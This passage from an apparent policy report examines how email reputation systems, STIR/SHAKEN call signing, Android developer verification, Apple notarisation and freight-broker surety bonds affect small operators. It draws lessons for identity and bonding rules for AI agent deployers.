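Upkeep is a simpler reason to give up a mail server. Setting up the three checks might take an afternoon, but somebody has to filter spam, install security updates and fix the machine whenever it fails, for as long as the server runs.

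The complaint about private reputation scores seems more plausible. After a message passes the checks, the receiving company still decides whether to deliver it to the inbox, put it in the junk folder or refuse it. The company relies partly on its own record of the sending address and domain, such as how often users have marked mail from them as spam. The formula is secret, and a small sender may see little or nothing of its own score.

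Self-hosters often complain that large providers junk or refuse mail that passes every authentication check. A home server may send too few messages to build a good reputation. Its IP address may also be close to a spammer's, a problem bot operators also have. These complaints don't show how common such refusals are, but they describe a barrier that better authentication can't remove.

Microsoft acknowledged in a notice that a problem could cause "certain IP addresses" to be "temporarily rejected at higher rates". It didn't say which addresses or why, and asked senders to keep submitting support tickets. If the ten-person firm's confirmations had gone missing that week, it could have checked its SPF and DKIM settings and found nothing to fix.

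Large providers reasonably reply that spammers can pass every check too, just as fraudsters can get website certificates. Providers also can't safely publish their filtering formulas, because spammers would adjust their mail to get through. But the need to keep the formulas secret doesn't explain why a provider can't tell an honest sender that it has blocked a whole range of addresses, or give the sender a way to appeal.

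Shops could likewise accept a hobbyist's credential as genuine and then refuse her agent because of a score she can't see.

Email also has a more expensive tier of verification. Under a standard called BIMI, a mail service can show a sender's logo beside the sender's messages. To show the logo, Gmail requires a certificate from an issuer that has checked the sender's right to use it, and these certificates cost hundreds of dollars a year or more. Messages can still be delivered without a logo, so the requirement doesn't exclude anyone, but it may give well-known brands an advantage in getting their mail opened.

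### Signed phone calls

Callers can fake their numbers much as emailers can fake their addresses. Congress responded with the TRACED Act of 2019. As the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) recounts, the law told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make carriers adopt a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. They had until 30 June 2021 to do so on the internet-based parts of their networks. A call works like this:

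1. The carrier that puts the call onto the network signs a record containing its own name, the calling number and an attestation level.
2. Other carriers pass the record along with the call.
3. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The attestation level states how much the first carrier knows about the caller. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the three levels:

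| Level | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It originated the call, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It originated the call and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It cannot meet the conditions for A or B, for instance because the call came from abroad |

Callers can't sign their own calls, so how far others trust a call depends on the caller's carrier. A carrier may hire another company to do the technical work, but it must choose the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate. Resellers without their own network equipment don't have to sign. Their wholesale carrier signs for them, often without knowing who is calling.

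To get a certificate, a carrier first needs a token from the system's administrator. The token requires a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company number and, in most cases, an entry in the FCC's database of carriers' plans against robocalls (automated calls, many of them fraudulent). Carriers also needed direct access to phone numbers until 2021, when the system's governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), dropped that condition. It had kept out some carriers that got their numbers from other carriers.

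Few carriers now say they can't get a token. The FCC found this claim in 338 filings, 3.2% of those in its database. In 272 of them, the carrier's real reason was that it had no suitable network equipment, and in another 57 the FCC thought the explanation was inadequate.

The rest came from relay services, which help people with hearing or speech disabilities make calls. One of them, the video relay company Convo, says it isn't eligible for a token because it isn't a phone company. Its carrier intends to sign its users' calls at level C, and Convo fears that other carriers will then block them or mark them as spam. Nobody suspects these callers of fraud, but the entry conditions only fit phone companies. An issuer of agent credentials that required a company registration number would exclude hobbyists in the same way, perhaps without meaning to.

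### What signing costs

The fees are low and have fallen. Carriers paid between $825 and $240,000 a year under the 2020 policy (STI-GA, 2020), and the range for 2026 is $450 to $97,500 (STI-GA, 2026). Between those limits, the fee is proportional to revenue. At the current rate, carriers with revenue below about $16.6 million pay the minimum.

A carrier with $500,000 in revenue therefore pays $450, or 0.09% of its revenue, while one with $50 billion pays about 0.0002%. The small carrier's share is over 400 times as large, but $450 is unlikely to put it out of business.

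Equipment and staff time cost more than the fee. NTCA (2021), an association of rural carriers, told the FCC that its members expected substantial costs and that vendors had not cut their prices over the previous year. Paperwork can also cause problems for carriers. In 2025 the administrator revoked 99 tokens because carriers hadn't paid their fees and 99 because they hadn't supplied revenue data on time. It later restored 40 of the tokens revoked over fees and 20 of those revoked over revenue data.

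Still, more than 550 carriers joined in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900. Most signed up between June and September, after the FCC ruled that carriers could no longer use another company's certificate. Many small carriers could evidently have joined earlier but had no reason to until the rule changed.

A carrier can do everything required and still lose the benefit of signing its calls, because signatures don't survive passing through older, non-internet equipment, which another company may own. TransNexus, a software company that serves hundreds of carriers, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8% of the calls reaching those carriers arrived signed. That was a record, up from 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Many honest calls still arrive unsigned, so a carrier that blocked every unsigned call would cut off a large part of its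 customers' conversations.

### Two extra years for small carriers

In 2020 the FCC gave carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines an extra two years, until 30 June 2023, to start authenticating calls. FCC staff later explained that small carriers might face substantial costs and had trouble getting suitable equipment. They also served only a small percentage of subscribers, so the FCC expected the delay to do limited harm.

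But a carrier with few subscribers can send many robocalls. In December 2021 the FCC concluded that some small carriers were a large and growing source of them, and shortened their extension to June 2022. Its order, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (Federal Register, 2022), cites TNS, which analyses calls for carriers. TNS found that the six largest carriers' share of high-risk calls fell from 11% in 2019 to 6% in 2020 and 4% in the first half of 2021. It argued that robocallers were moving to small networks as large carriers began to sign calls, and that the extension had probably led to more unwanted internet calls.

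The FCC noted that nobody had disputed this, but the timing weakens the evidence. Most of the fall came between 2019 and 2020, and the FCC didn't grant the extension until September 2020. Robocallers were already leaving the largest carriers, or those carriers were getting better at stopping them, before small carriers had any exemption. The extension probably made small carriers' networks more attractive to robocallers, but it probably didn't start the shift.

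The FCC withdrew the extension from small carriers that provide calls only over other companies' connections, but not from those that sell their own lines. Investigators seldom traced robocalls to carriers with their own lines, which often knew their customers personally. The carriers that lost the extension included what one company called a "cottage industry" of internet calling firms that served robocallers. The FCC also gave any small carrier 90 days to start signing if it suspected the carrier of originating illegal robocalls and the carrier failed to deal with them when told.

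Consumer and privacy groups objected that honest firms in the second group would lose their extra time too. The FCC accepted that not all of these firms were to blame, but it had evidence that they could manage without it. Of 328 carriers that provided calls only over other companies' connections, 32% had already fully adopted the system, compared with 12% of other carriers. The rural carriers that found signing hardest kept their full two years.

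Size therefore predicted risk poorly, though it was a reasonable guide to who would struggle with the cost. An exemption for small agent deployers would also be easier to abuse, because a fraudster can set up many small deployers more easily than many phone companies.

### Robocalls with the highest rating

Signing hasn't stopped robocallers, because a careless or dishonest carrier can give their calls level A. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers and gave level A to 3,978 robocalls that used faked numbers and an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.

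The levels give some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But A-level calls are so much more common that, on these figures, they account for roughly two in five signed robocalls. The ten carriers whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

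Small carriers do worse on average. The FCC cites TNS data from early 2025 in which certain leading carriers gave A-level attestations to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave them to 57%. But the worst abuse is concentrated in a few companies. The telecoms firm ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. If their owners couldn't return under new names, removing those 25 would probably do more good than any new requirement on the thousands of other carriers.

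The FCC received about 157,000 complaints about unwanted calls in 2020 and 164,000 in 2021, when the large carriers had to begin signing calls. Complaints then fell to 119,000 in 2022 and 96,000 in 2023. Signing may have contributed, since it lets investigators find the responsible carrier faster. But carriers were also blocking more calls, and some people may have stopped bothering to complain. A 2026 survey by the call-screening company Hiya still found that Americans received an average of seven unwanted calls a week.

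### Should carriers police their competitors?

In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring STI-GA, which sets the rules for tokens, to do more to keep bad carriers out. STI-GA would have to vet applicants more closely and judge whether they were likely to comply in future.

STI-GA would rather apply objective criteria, such as whether a carrier has filed the right forms, and let the government judge a carrier's character. *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026) warns that if STI-GA made those judgements, its board members would be investigating companies they compete with and might exclude them from the market. The twelve-member board includes AT&T, Comcast and Google, although small cable, rural and wireless carriers also have representatives.

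Industry bodies rarely turn down power over newcomers. STI-GA also wants to avoid lawsuits and extra costs, but the conflict of interest is real. A board of large AI companies that decided which agent deployers seemed trustworthy would have the same conflict, and might be less reluctant to use the power. Carriers that lose their tokens can at least appeal to the FCC, though by May 2026 none had.

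The FCC also asked whether carriers should be barred from blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam, once the rules for awarding an A are strict enough. Honest small carriers would then have a promise that their properly identified calls will get through, which small mail servers have never had for their mail. But as long as robocallers can get an A so easily, the promise would protect their calls too.

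## What happened when app developers had to identify themselves?

Google is beginning to block Android apps whose developers haven't registered their identity with the company. This is the closest current comparison to mandatory identity for AI agents. Google keeps the registry, makes the software that blocks unregistered apps, and competes with many of the developers it registers. Registered apps now account for nearly all installs. Nobody has shown whether registration has reduced malware or driven away volunteer developers, and the rule doesn't yet apply in the places where both effects would probably be largest.

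### What Google asks for

Android apps already carry signatures. A developer signs each version with a private key, and a phone normally accepts an update only if the key matches the version already installed. In August 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would also link these keys to verified developers. Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* and The Hacker News describe the steps for a developer who works only outside Google Play, the company's own store:

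1. She opens an account and gives Google her legal name, address and contact details. She may have to upload a government ID, and she pays $25 once.
2. She enters the app's package name, a unique label such as com.example.app, and a fingerprint of her signing key.
3. If the app already exists, she proves that she holds the private key. Google gives her a short piece of text, and she puts it inside a copy of the app, signs the copy and uploads it.
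4. Google links the name and the key to her account.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, gives Google's estimate that registering an app takes less than ten minutes.

Google enforces the rule on the phone itself. In June 2026 it began installing a program called the Android Developer Verifier, which checks that a verified developer has registered an app before the phone installs it. The program runs on certified devices, meaning those sold with Google's services. F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Holwerda (2026) explains in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification* that LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, doesn't include the check.

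The Verifier looks only at who registered an app. Google scans for malware separately, with a program called Play Protect.

### Three ways round the check

Students and hobbyists can open a free "limited distribution" account without showing a government ID. Google launched these accounts in August 2026 with a cap of 20 devices and has since raised it to 50.

Anyone can also install an unregistered app from a computer without waiting, using a developers' tool called Android Debug Bridge. Few ordinary users have heard of it.

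The third way is a setting on the phone that Google calls the advanced flow. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, lists ten steps, which come down to these:

1. The user turns on the phone's developer options, chooses to allow unverified apps and confirms that nobody is coercing her.
2. She enters her PIN and restarts the phone.
3. She waits 24 hours.
4. She goes back to the setting, accepts more warnings and allows unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

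The wait is meant to stop scammers from talking victims into installing a malicious app on the spot. A day later, the victim may have calmed down or asked a relative. The wait doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the app, and a user who picks "indefinitely" goes through it only once. But a developer who won't register will still lose the users who give up partway.

Keep Android Open adds that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, which it can update without changing the operating system. Google could therefore make the flow harder to use, or remove it, at any time.

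### The first two months

Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google (2026) limited this first phase to seven app stores: its own and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Transsion. In January 2027 it will begin extending the rule to every country, first for the same seven stores. Over the following months it will add all other sources of apps, including websites and open-source catalogues such as F-Droid.

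The only figures on registration come from Google. In November it said that developers had registered millions of apps, and that these apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide. In June it had said only that registered apps made up "a large majority" of installs from outside Google Play.

Registered apps can account for almost all installs even when many apps are unregistered. Suppose 100 popular apps have a million installs each and 1,000 small ones have 500 each. If only the popular apps register, they account for 99.5% of installs, but 91% of the apps are unregistered. Registration figures are also a poor guide to what developers think of the rule, because Google registered about 99% of the apps on Google Play automatically.

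There are no independent counts of malware or lost apps since September. Google's main argument in March, as summarised by daily.dev, was that malware is 90 times more common in apps from outside sources than on Google Play. Even if that is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of identity, because Google also reviews the apps in its store. Malware could also still be rare outside Google Play. If one in 100,000 installs from Google Play were malicious, 90 in 100,000 from elsewhere would be.

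The first phase can't show whether registration reduces malware. Google's complaint is about apps that people download from outside its store, often from websites, and the rule doesn't cover website downloads yet. If malware fell in the four countries this autumn, registration would probably not be the cause.

F-Droid's own records give a little independent evidence on volunteers. Its *Android Developer Vindication* (2026) lists 72 apps added and 58 archived in the roughly two weeks to 9 July. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes the update F-Droid was preparing in late September. Volunteers evidently hadn't abandoned the project by then, but they hadn't yet had to choose between registering and losing users.

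### Why F-Droid can't simply register its apps

In its statement of September 2025, F-Droid warned that the rule would end the project. Its objection comes from the way it produces apps:

1. An author publishes an app's source code. F-Droid's team inspects the code for advertising, trackers and anything that isn't open source.
2. F-Droid compiles the code on its own machines, so that users know the app matches what the author published.
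3. F-Droid signs the app with its own key. If the author has set the app up so that F-Droid's version comes out identical to the author's, F-Droid can distribute it under the author's signature instead.

Google wants the same developer to register an app's package name and prove possession of its signing key. For many apps distributed through F-Droid, the author chose the name but F-Droid holds the key.

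An app's author could register with Google, but she would need F-Droid to sign the proof Google requires. Users pointed out in the F-Droid forum thread *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading* that the project had no process for this, and one user expected F-Droid to create one in time. That seems fixable, but the requirement that authors identify themselves to Google is a harder problem. Many of F-Droid's contributors use pseudonyms, and F-Droid says it cannot require them to register.

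F-Droid could register the apps itself. When two keys share a package name, Google gives priority to the one with more than half of all known installs. Suppose 1,000 people have an app from F-Droid and 100 have it from the author's website. F-Droid could then claim the name, and the author would have to rename her own app or ask Google for an exception. If most people had got the app from the author, F-Droid would have to ask instead. Google's *Registering Android package names* says Google may reject such requests. F-Droid says that taking over the names would amount to seizing exclusive distribution rights.

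Identical builds would avoid the conflict, because there would be only one key to register, but they are not always possible. The developer of evcc, an app for solar car charging, tried many times to produce them, then switched to F-Droid's signature. Anyone who had installed evcc before 26 June had to uninstall and reinstall it. Users of ShizuCallRecorder, a call recorder, had to do the same in July, when the app moved from F-Droid's key to its author's.

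F-Droid could also rename every app and register them all as its own. Its users would have to reinstall thousands of apps, and F-Droid would be accountable to Google for code that strangers wrote. Under Google's terms, distributing one harmful app can be enough to lose an account, which could put the whole catalogue at risk.

F-Droid therefore has a stronger case on anonymity than on keys. It could probably solve the key problem, though this would take a good deal of work and annoy some users. But it has no way to register an author who refuses to give her name, unless F-Droid itself vouches for the app.

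### Google's reply

Google has made several concessions since 2025, including the limited accounts and the advanced flow. It has also worked on the problem of keys, and its *Register package names with the Android Developer Console API* describes how a store can register an app for its developer even if the store manages the key. Its *Android developer verification* links to a guide for open-source catalogues. These tools reduce the paperwork, but each app still needs a verified account.

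Google argues that anonymity lets people who spread malware come back under a new name. It picked the first four countries because app scams, often by repeat offenders, hit them hard. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* answers that registration can at most slow down offenders Google has already caught, by making them create or buy another account.

Identity checks may be useful even if they only slow repeat offenders. A scammer who loses an account every week would pay $1,300 a year in fees, which is trivial for a profitable fraud, but finding 52 people willing to lend their IDs would be much harder. How much this deters scammers depends on the price of a stolen or borrowed identity, and the same would be true for AI agents.

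The LineageOS developers, whom Holwerda quotes, think the fraud is real and that tighter control over developers may also be convenient for Google. Keep Android Open urged people to complain to competition authorities, and more than 70 organisations backed the campaign, but F-Droid wrote in July 2026 that legislators and regulators had been "unreceptive".

### Apple's account and notarisation

Apple has long been stricter. Distributing iPhone apps to the public costs a developer $99 a year, so a volunteer who maintains a free app for ten years pays Apple $990 and Google $25. Apple waives the fee for some non-profits, schools and government bodies. Its store displays an individual developer's legal name, which makes anonymous publishing practically impossible. A developer without a paid account can put her own app on her own iPhone, but she must reinstall it every seven days to keep it working.

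On Mac computers, Apple lets people install software from anywhere and uses a lighter check called notarisation:

1. The developer signs the program with a certificate that comes with her paid account.
2. She uploads it to Apple, whose computers scan it for malicious code.
3. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a signed ticket.
4. The user's Mac looks for the ticket when she first opens the program, and warns her or blocks it if there is none. She can override this in the settings.

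In March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple extended notarisation to the apps in those stores, added a review by its staff, and gave users no way to override a refusal. An app that never appears in Apple's store therefore still needs Apple's approval.

### What the courts accepted

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game from its App Store for using Epic's own payment system. Epic wanted to distribute iPhone apps outside the store. Apple argued that its control over distribution protected users' security and privacy.

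In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted this as a legitimate reason under federal competition law, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit agreed. Once Apple had given a plausible security reason, Epic had to prove that an alternative would work nearly as well without costing Apple significantly more. Epic suggested using something like the Mac's notarisation on iPhones, but the courts found that it had not proved this.

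Epic did win an order under Californian law that allowed developers to tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. Apple responded by charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through outside links, and by showing customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. She had seen internal messages in which Apple's staff discussed how to make the warning sound scarier. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December, though it thought Apple might be entitled to charge something.

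Without those messages, it would have been hard to prove that the warning was meant to deter customers rather than protect them. A shop that showed an alarming notice whenever a customer connected an unfamiliar agent could also claim to be protecting customers, and a small deployer could hardly afford years of litigation to obtain the shop's emails.

### What the European Commission accepted

Under the DMA, Apple may take measures to protect an iPhone from outside apps and stores only if it justifies those measures as strictly necessary and proportionate.

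In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It found that Apple had not shown that its restrictions were objectively necessary and proportionate.

On the same day, the Commission gave a preliminary view that Apple's terms for other app stores also broke the law. It objected to Apple's fees, the confusing steps users had to follow, and overly strict conditions on who could take part. Apple's original terms had required anyone opening a store to provide a €1 million bank letter of credit, which few volunteers could get.

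Neither step settled whether notarisation itself is lawful. The Commission had said in June 2024 that it was looking separately into the checks Apple uses to approve outside apps and stores. Google is subject to the same provision, so once its developer verification rule takes effect in Europe, it may have to show that the rule is strictly necessary.

These two approaches could produce opposite results for agents. Suppose a marketplace, citing security, accepts agents only from companies that have passed a $50,000 audit. Under the American test, a ten-person firm would have to show that a cheaper check works nearly as well, and it would need fraud data that only the marketplace has. If a rule like the DMA's covered the marketplace, it would have to produce that data.

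### When the registrar is also a competitor

Apple's treatment of Epic in 2024 shows how much power an issuer can have over a developer whose identity nobody doubts. In March Apple closed the Swedish developer account that Epic needed to open a store in the EU, saying that it could not trust Epic to keep to its agreements. Apple restored the account two days later, after the European Commission asked questions. In July, according to Epic, Apple twice refused to notarise the store because its install button looked too much like Apple's own, a reason that has little to do with malware. Apple then approved the store on condition that Epic change the button later.

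Apple had some reason to distrust Epic, which had deliberately broken their contract in 2020. But Epic had the Commission's attention and money for lawyers, and a small developer would probably have had neither.

Google has a similar conflict of interest over advertising, which earns it most of its money. F-Droid complains that the terms for registered developers let Google cut off anyone who distributes "malware" but don't define the word. Google has already banned ad blockers from its store, and F-Droid says Google has classed some of them as malware. There can be a security reason for this, because a program that removes adverts from other apps may be able to see their traffic. But an ad blocker's developer can't easily tell whether security or advertising revenue mattered more to Google.

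Before enforcement began, The Hacker News noted that Google hadn't explained how developers it flagged by mistake could appeal. An AI company that issued agent credentials could write equally vague terms. If a deployer then lost its credential, having no way to appeal would hurt it far more than the fee would.

### Volunteers and anonymous authors

Few developers will give up a useful app over Google's $25 fee, though it is a bigger obstacle for a student in Indonesia than for one in Germany. The ID check is probably the greater deterrent, because a developer may not want her name linked to an app that helps people avoid censorship or keep medical records private. Even if Google kept her name secret, it might still have to give it to a government. The Hacker News reports that Google hadn't made clear what it would store or for how long.

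When the rule applies to F-Droid in 2027, a count of the apps that disappear will be hard to interpret. Keep Android Open tells developers to protest by refusing to register, so some of the missing apps will belong to people who could easily have complied.

The limited accounts would suit a hobbyist who runs her own shopping agent. As its only user, she would stay well under the cap of 50 devices and would need neither a fee nor an ID. The accounts are much less useful to a developer who gives an app to thousands of strangers, because beyond 50 devices she has to identify herself or send her users through the 24-hour wait.

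Rules for agents could avoid part of this problem by requiring the person who runs an agent, instead of the person who wrote it, to identify themselves. The author of an open-source agent could then stay anonymous, but every user would have to register. If registering takes ten minutes, 5,000 users would spend more than 800 hours on it in total, compared with ten minutes for a single author.

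## Would a compulsory bond shut out small deployers?

A $75,000 bond, the amount US freight brokers must carry, would probably not shut out a ten-person firm with good credit, which might pay $1,500 a year for it. It could shut out a new firm with weak credit, and would almost certainly shut out a hobbyist who only wants her agent to buy paper. The US government began enforcing this amount for freight brokers in December 2013, up from $10,000 for most of them. About a third lost their licences within weeks, though many of those may already have been inactive.

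### How a bond works

A deployer buys a surety bond from a surety company, which guarantees the deployer's debts up to a limit. A public body usually holds the bond for the benefit of people the deployer might harm. *Credit Service Bond Form*, a form for credit service businesses in Virginia, binds the business and its surety to the state for the benefit of anyone harmed when the business breaks the law that governs it. In such forms, the "principal" is the bonded business, though the word otherwise means the person an agent acts for.

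For the firm that buys supplies for two hundred offices, a bond might work like this:

1. The firm applies for a $75,000 bond. The surety examines its finances, charges a yearly premium and has the firm agree to repay any claim.
2. The firm's agent orders four hundred boxes of paper instead of four, and the shop loses $3,000 on shipping and returns. The firm is liable but doesn't pay.
3. The shop makes a claim on the bond. The surety investigates and pays the shop $3,000.
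4. The surety demands the $3,000 from the firm.

An insurer normally bears the loss itself, whereas a surety expects the firm to reimburse it and so, like a lender, closely examines whether the firm could repay. Insurance also usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, but a bond can compensate victims of fraud.

A firm that posts a cash deposit doesn't need a surety, so it doesn't have to pass a credit check. But it must be able to do without the $75,000 it leaves with a regulator or trustee until it closes, when it gets back whatever remains.

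A bond may also be too small. A licence bond form from the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance caps the surety's total liability at the face amount, however many years of premiums the business has paid. If a faulty agent cost shops $400,000, a $75,000 bond with that cap would cover less than a fifth of their losses.

### Deployers with little to lose

The economic case for bonds comes from the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. He may therefore take up risky activities that he should avoid, and be too careless when he does. He also has less reason to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for the full $100,000 would cover losses he would never have borne.

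Many small deployers are in this position. A company set up to hold a single agent may be worse, because its owner can choose to put almost nothing into it. Shavell notes that Delaware set no minimum capital for new companies. Fortune (2026) describes a Delaware proposal for an "artificial intelligence company", which would give people harmed by an autonomous system a defined entity to sue for damages. The A-corp proposed in *How to Count AIs* (2026) would do the same. But a shop that sues will recover little if the company has only $100 in the bank. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, warn of shell companies that have an owner on paper but cannot pay a claim.

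A bond would get the shop paid, but it might not make the deployer more careful. If the deployer is a firm with only $5,000, the surety can recover only $5,000 from it, so the firm has no more to lose than before. The firm has a new reason to test its agent carefully only if the surety charges careless firms more, refuses to renew their bonds, or can recover the money from somebody else. Sureties commonly ask the owners of small companies to promise to repay them personally. An owner who has signed such a promise can no longer avoid the loss by putting the agent in a company with no assets.

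Shavell reached a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance, which improves safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, it may reduce safety, because the customer no longer bears the loss. A bond avoids part of this problem for firms that can repay, because the surety has a right to recover its payout from them. But Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that paying the premium leaves people with less to lose. Someone with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has $90,000 left at stake.

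Financial requirements also exclude some people who ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who were able and willing to pay the expected losses. In his 2005 model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm an accident would cause.

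Premiums are easier to pay than the full sum, but they can still exclude people. In another of Shavell's examples, a person has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. A fair premium for $500,000 of cover is then $5,000. Someone might expect to earn more than that from the activity but be unable to pay the premium before the earnings arrive. A new deployer may be in this position.

### What a $75,000 guarantee would cost

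Suppose, for illustration, that a surety charges 2% a year to a firm with strong credit and 10% to one with weak credit, and that money held in a deposit could otherwise have earned 8%.

| How the firm guarantees $75,000 | Cost per year | Cost for each of 200 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, strong credit | $1,500 | $7.50 |
| Cash deposit | $6,000 | $30.00 |
| Bond, weak credit | $7,500 | $37.50 |

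The two bonded firms could run identical agents. The one with weaker credit pays $6,000 more because the surety doubts that it would repay a claim, and it would still pay more if it tested its agent more thoroughly than the other firm. It could save $1,500 by depositing $75,000, but a firm with that much to spare would probably have better credit.

A provider with strong credit and a million subscribers would also pay $1,500, or 0.15 cents per subscriber. But the bond would protect people much less from the provider's mistakes, guaranteeing only 7.5 cents per subscriber, compared with $375 for each of the small firm's offices. That may not matter if the provider is rich enough to pay claims itself, though such a provider would have little need for a bond.

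For the hobbyist, even the cheapest option would cost more than the paper, if a surety would deal with her at all.

Setting the bond too high could also push business away from the firms that comply. Cowen and Pearson compare it to making US banks fund 80% of their business with capital, which would shift lending to less regulated companies. Shops might similarly get more visits from unbonded agents, whose operators could have afforded a smaller bond.

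### One bond for a thousand agents?

A bond could cover a deployer, an agent or a transaction. The choice matters a great deal to a deployer that starts a thousand agents a year and runs each for an hour.

If the bond covers the deployer, a firm with strong credit pays $1,500, or $1.50 per agent. This is cheap and easy to administer. But the agents probably share a model and much of their software, so one fault could affect them all. If all thousand caused losses in the same year, the bond would provide only $75 for each.

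The rule could be ruinous or almost free, depending on how sureties charge. If every agent needs its own yearly bond, the same firm pays $1.5 million. If sureties charged by the hour instead, each agent would cost about 17 cents and all of them $171, though the paperwork would probably cost more.

A compulsory bond would also require someone to decide what counts as one agent. Cowen and Pearson describe an agent as a loop of code that calls a language model. The same code can call several models, and different programs can call the same model. A deployer facing a $1.5 million bill for a thousand agents would have a strong incentive to count them as one.

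The fee for a guarantee on each transaction could be proportional to the purchase price. At 1%, the hobbyist would pay 40 cents on a $40 order and nothing while her agent was idle. But the guarantee would not cover harm unrelated to a purchase, such as an agent overloading a shop's website or breaking into its systems.

In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel instead suggests a small fee on each transaction, which payment companies and businesses that rent out computing power would collect. He argues that the fee would be trivial at normal volumes and prohibitive at the volumes that abuse requires. Small deployers wouldn't need a credit check. But unlike a bond, a fee doesn't guarantee compensation, so the shop with four hundred unwanted boxes would get nothing unless the money went into a compensation fund.

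One bond per deployer seems the most workable option for a shopping agent, provided the amount rises with the deployer's sales. A flat amount would be too much for the smallest deployers and too little for the largest.

### The freight brokers' bond

A freight broker finds a trucking company to carry a customer's goods. The customer pays the broker, who then pays the trucking company. The bond exists to pay trucking companies if a broker fails or cheats and leaves them unpaid.

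In July 2012 Congress raised the bond for most brokers from $10,000 to $75,000, and for brokers of household moves from $25,000 to $75,000. The rule took effect on 1 October 2013. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees the trade, gave brokers 60 days to comply before it began to revoke licences.

DC Velocity (2013) reported that nearly 2,000 brokers had lost their licences in the first week, while a bond seller quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking said 3,800 had lost theirs in the first three days. By 11 December, 7,561 had lost their licences, or 35% of all brokers, according to a count by the small brokers' association reported in Overdrive. Heavy Duty Trucking expected the number of brokers to end the year below 14,000, down from a peak of just under 22,000 in March.

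The Transportation Intermediaries Association, a larger trade group that had supported the increase, told CCJ that many of these brokers had not been in business for some time and that the register was out of date. Heavy Duty Trucking also reported the view that the departing brokers had moved only a small share of the country's freight. The cost makes this plausible, since FMCSA's *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2013) estimated it at about $15.9 million a year in total, or roughly $760 for each of 21,000 brokers. An active broker would be unlikely to close over $760 a year, but someone with an unused licence might give it up.

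Some brokers' costs could have risen by much more than the average, however. At the illustrative rates above, the yearly price would have risen from $200 to $1,500 for a broker with strong credit, and from $1,000 to $7,500 for one with weak credit. *Freight broker surety bond amount increased to $75,000*, a bond seller's page, quotes prices from $938, subject to the surety's assessment of the applicant.

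These counts all end within weeks of the deadline, so it is unclear how many of the brokers came back. According to The Truckers Report, the small brokers' association predicted that few would reopen and that up to 75% of all brokers might eventually lose their licences. The association was fighting the rule in court at the time, so its forecast deserves some caution.

About 2,000 new brokers still registered in 2013, and Heavy Duty Trucking noted a rise in September, before enforcement began. But many of the newcomers were trucking companies that occasionally passed loads to others, and the same law required them to get a broker's licence. Their registrations therefore don't show that it was still easy to start a brokerage from nothing.

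The evidence on competition and fraud is weaker still. Fewer licences would mean greater concentration only if the departing brokers had handled a meaningful share of the freight. A count of licences also can't show whether customers paid more or truckers lost less to dishonest brokers. That would require comparing fees and unpaid bills before and after the change, and separating the bond's effect from normal swings in the freight market.

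Some brokers appear to have evaded the rule. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition (2019) complained that people were arranging freight without a licence or bond by calling themselves "dispatchers". The coalition opposed the bond, so it had a motive to say the bond wasn't working. Still, an agent deployer could just as easily call its product a "browser assistant". FMCSA later proposed rules to ensure that the assets behind a guarantee were readily available, and to suspend brokers immediately in some cases, which suggests it doubted that a $75,000 guarantee always paid out in full.

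The small brokers' legal challenge failed. Their association had asked FMCSA in August 2013 to exempt all brokers. In November, a federal appeals court refused to delay enforcement, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Group Loses Appeal to Stop Broker Bond Hike* (2013). FMCSA rejected the exemption in March 2015. The coalition tried again, arguing that FMCSA had concluded in 2010 that bonds above $25,000 for household goods brokers would be anti-competitive and hurt small businesses. FMCSA (2020) treated this as a new application and invited public comments.

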